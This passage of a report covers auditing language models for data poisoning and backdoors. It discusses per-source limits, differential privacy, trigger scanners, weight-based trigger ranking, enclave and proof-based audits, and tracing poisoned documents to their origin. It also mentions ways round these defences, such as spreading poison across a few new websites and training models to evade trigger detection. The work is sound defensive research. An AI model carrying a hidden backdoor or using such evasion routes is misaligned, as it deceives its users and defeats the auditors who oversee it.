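A developer could limit each source to 100 documents, since attacks with that many poisoned documents failed in the experiments. But collecting a billion documents would then take 10 million sources, and an attacker could get around the limit by setting up three websites. That number also applies only to the gibberish attack, and other behaviours may need fewer documents or more. Differential privacy is similarly limited, because its guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows.

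### Searching the model for triggers

An auditor can also search the finished model for a backdoor, since the backdoor may not be detectable in the data. Models tend to memorise poisoned text, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones, though it has no formal guarantee.

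The approach depends on the trigger appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests this on a model with a backdoor that reacts to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely written texts related to the backdoor, and it was a question about a book title, which would not have triggered it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that uses a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model, to rank every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Khilar fixed the ranking rule before testing it on new backdoors in two small models. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top token was part of the trigger. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked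 first in some part of the weights.

An auditor who isn't allowed to see the weights could have the developer run such a search inside an enclave. ZkAudit's audit functions can also use the weights, although nobody has shown how much computation a proof of a trigger search would take. If the search finds a suspicious phrase, the developer can count the committed documents that contain it, and the origin records show where those documents came from. If 250 documents with the same odd phrase all came from three new websites, the auditor has a strong lead.

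The lead is weaker if the trigger is ordinary text, as in some of Hu and colleagues' experiments, because many harmless documents may contain it too. If a trait needs no trigger, as with the student's love of cats, there is no trigger text to search for.
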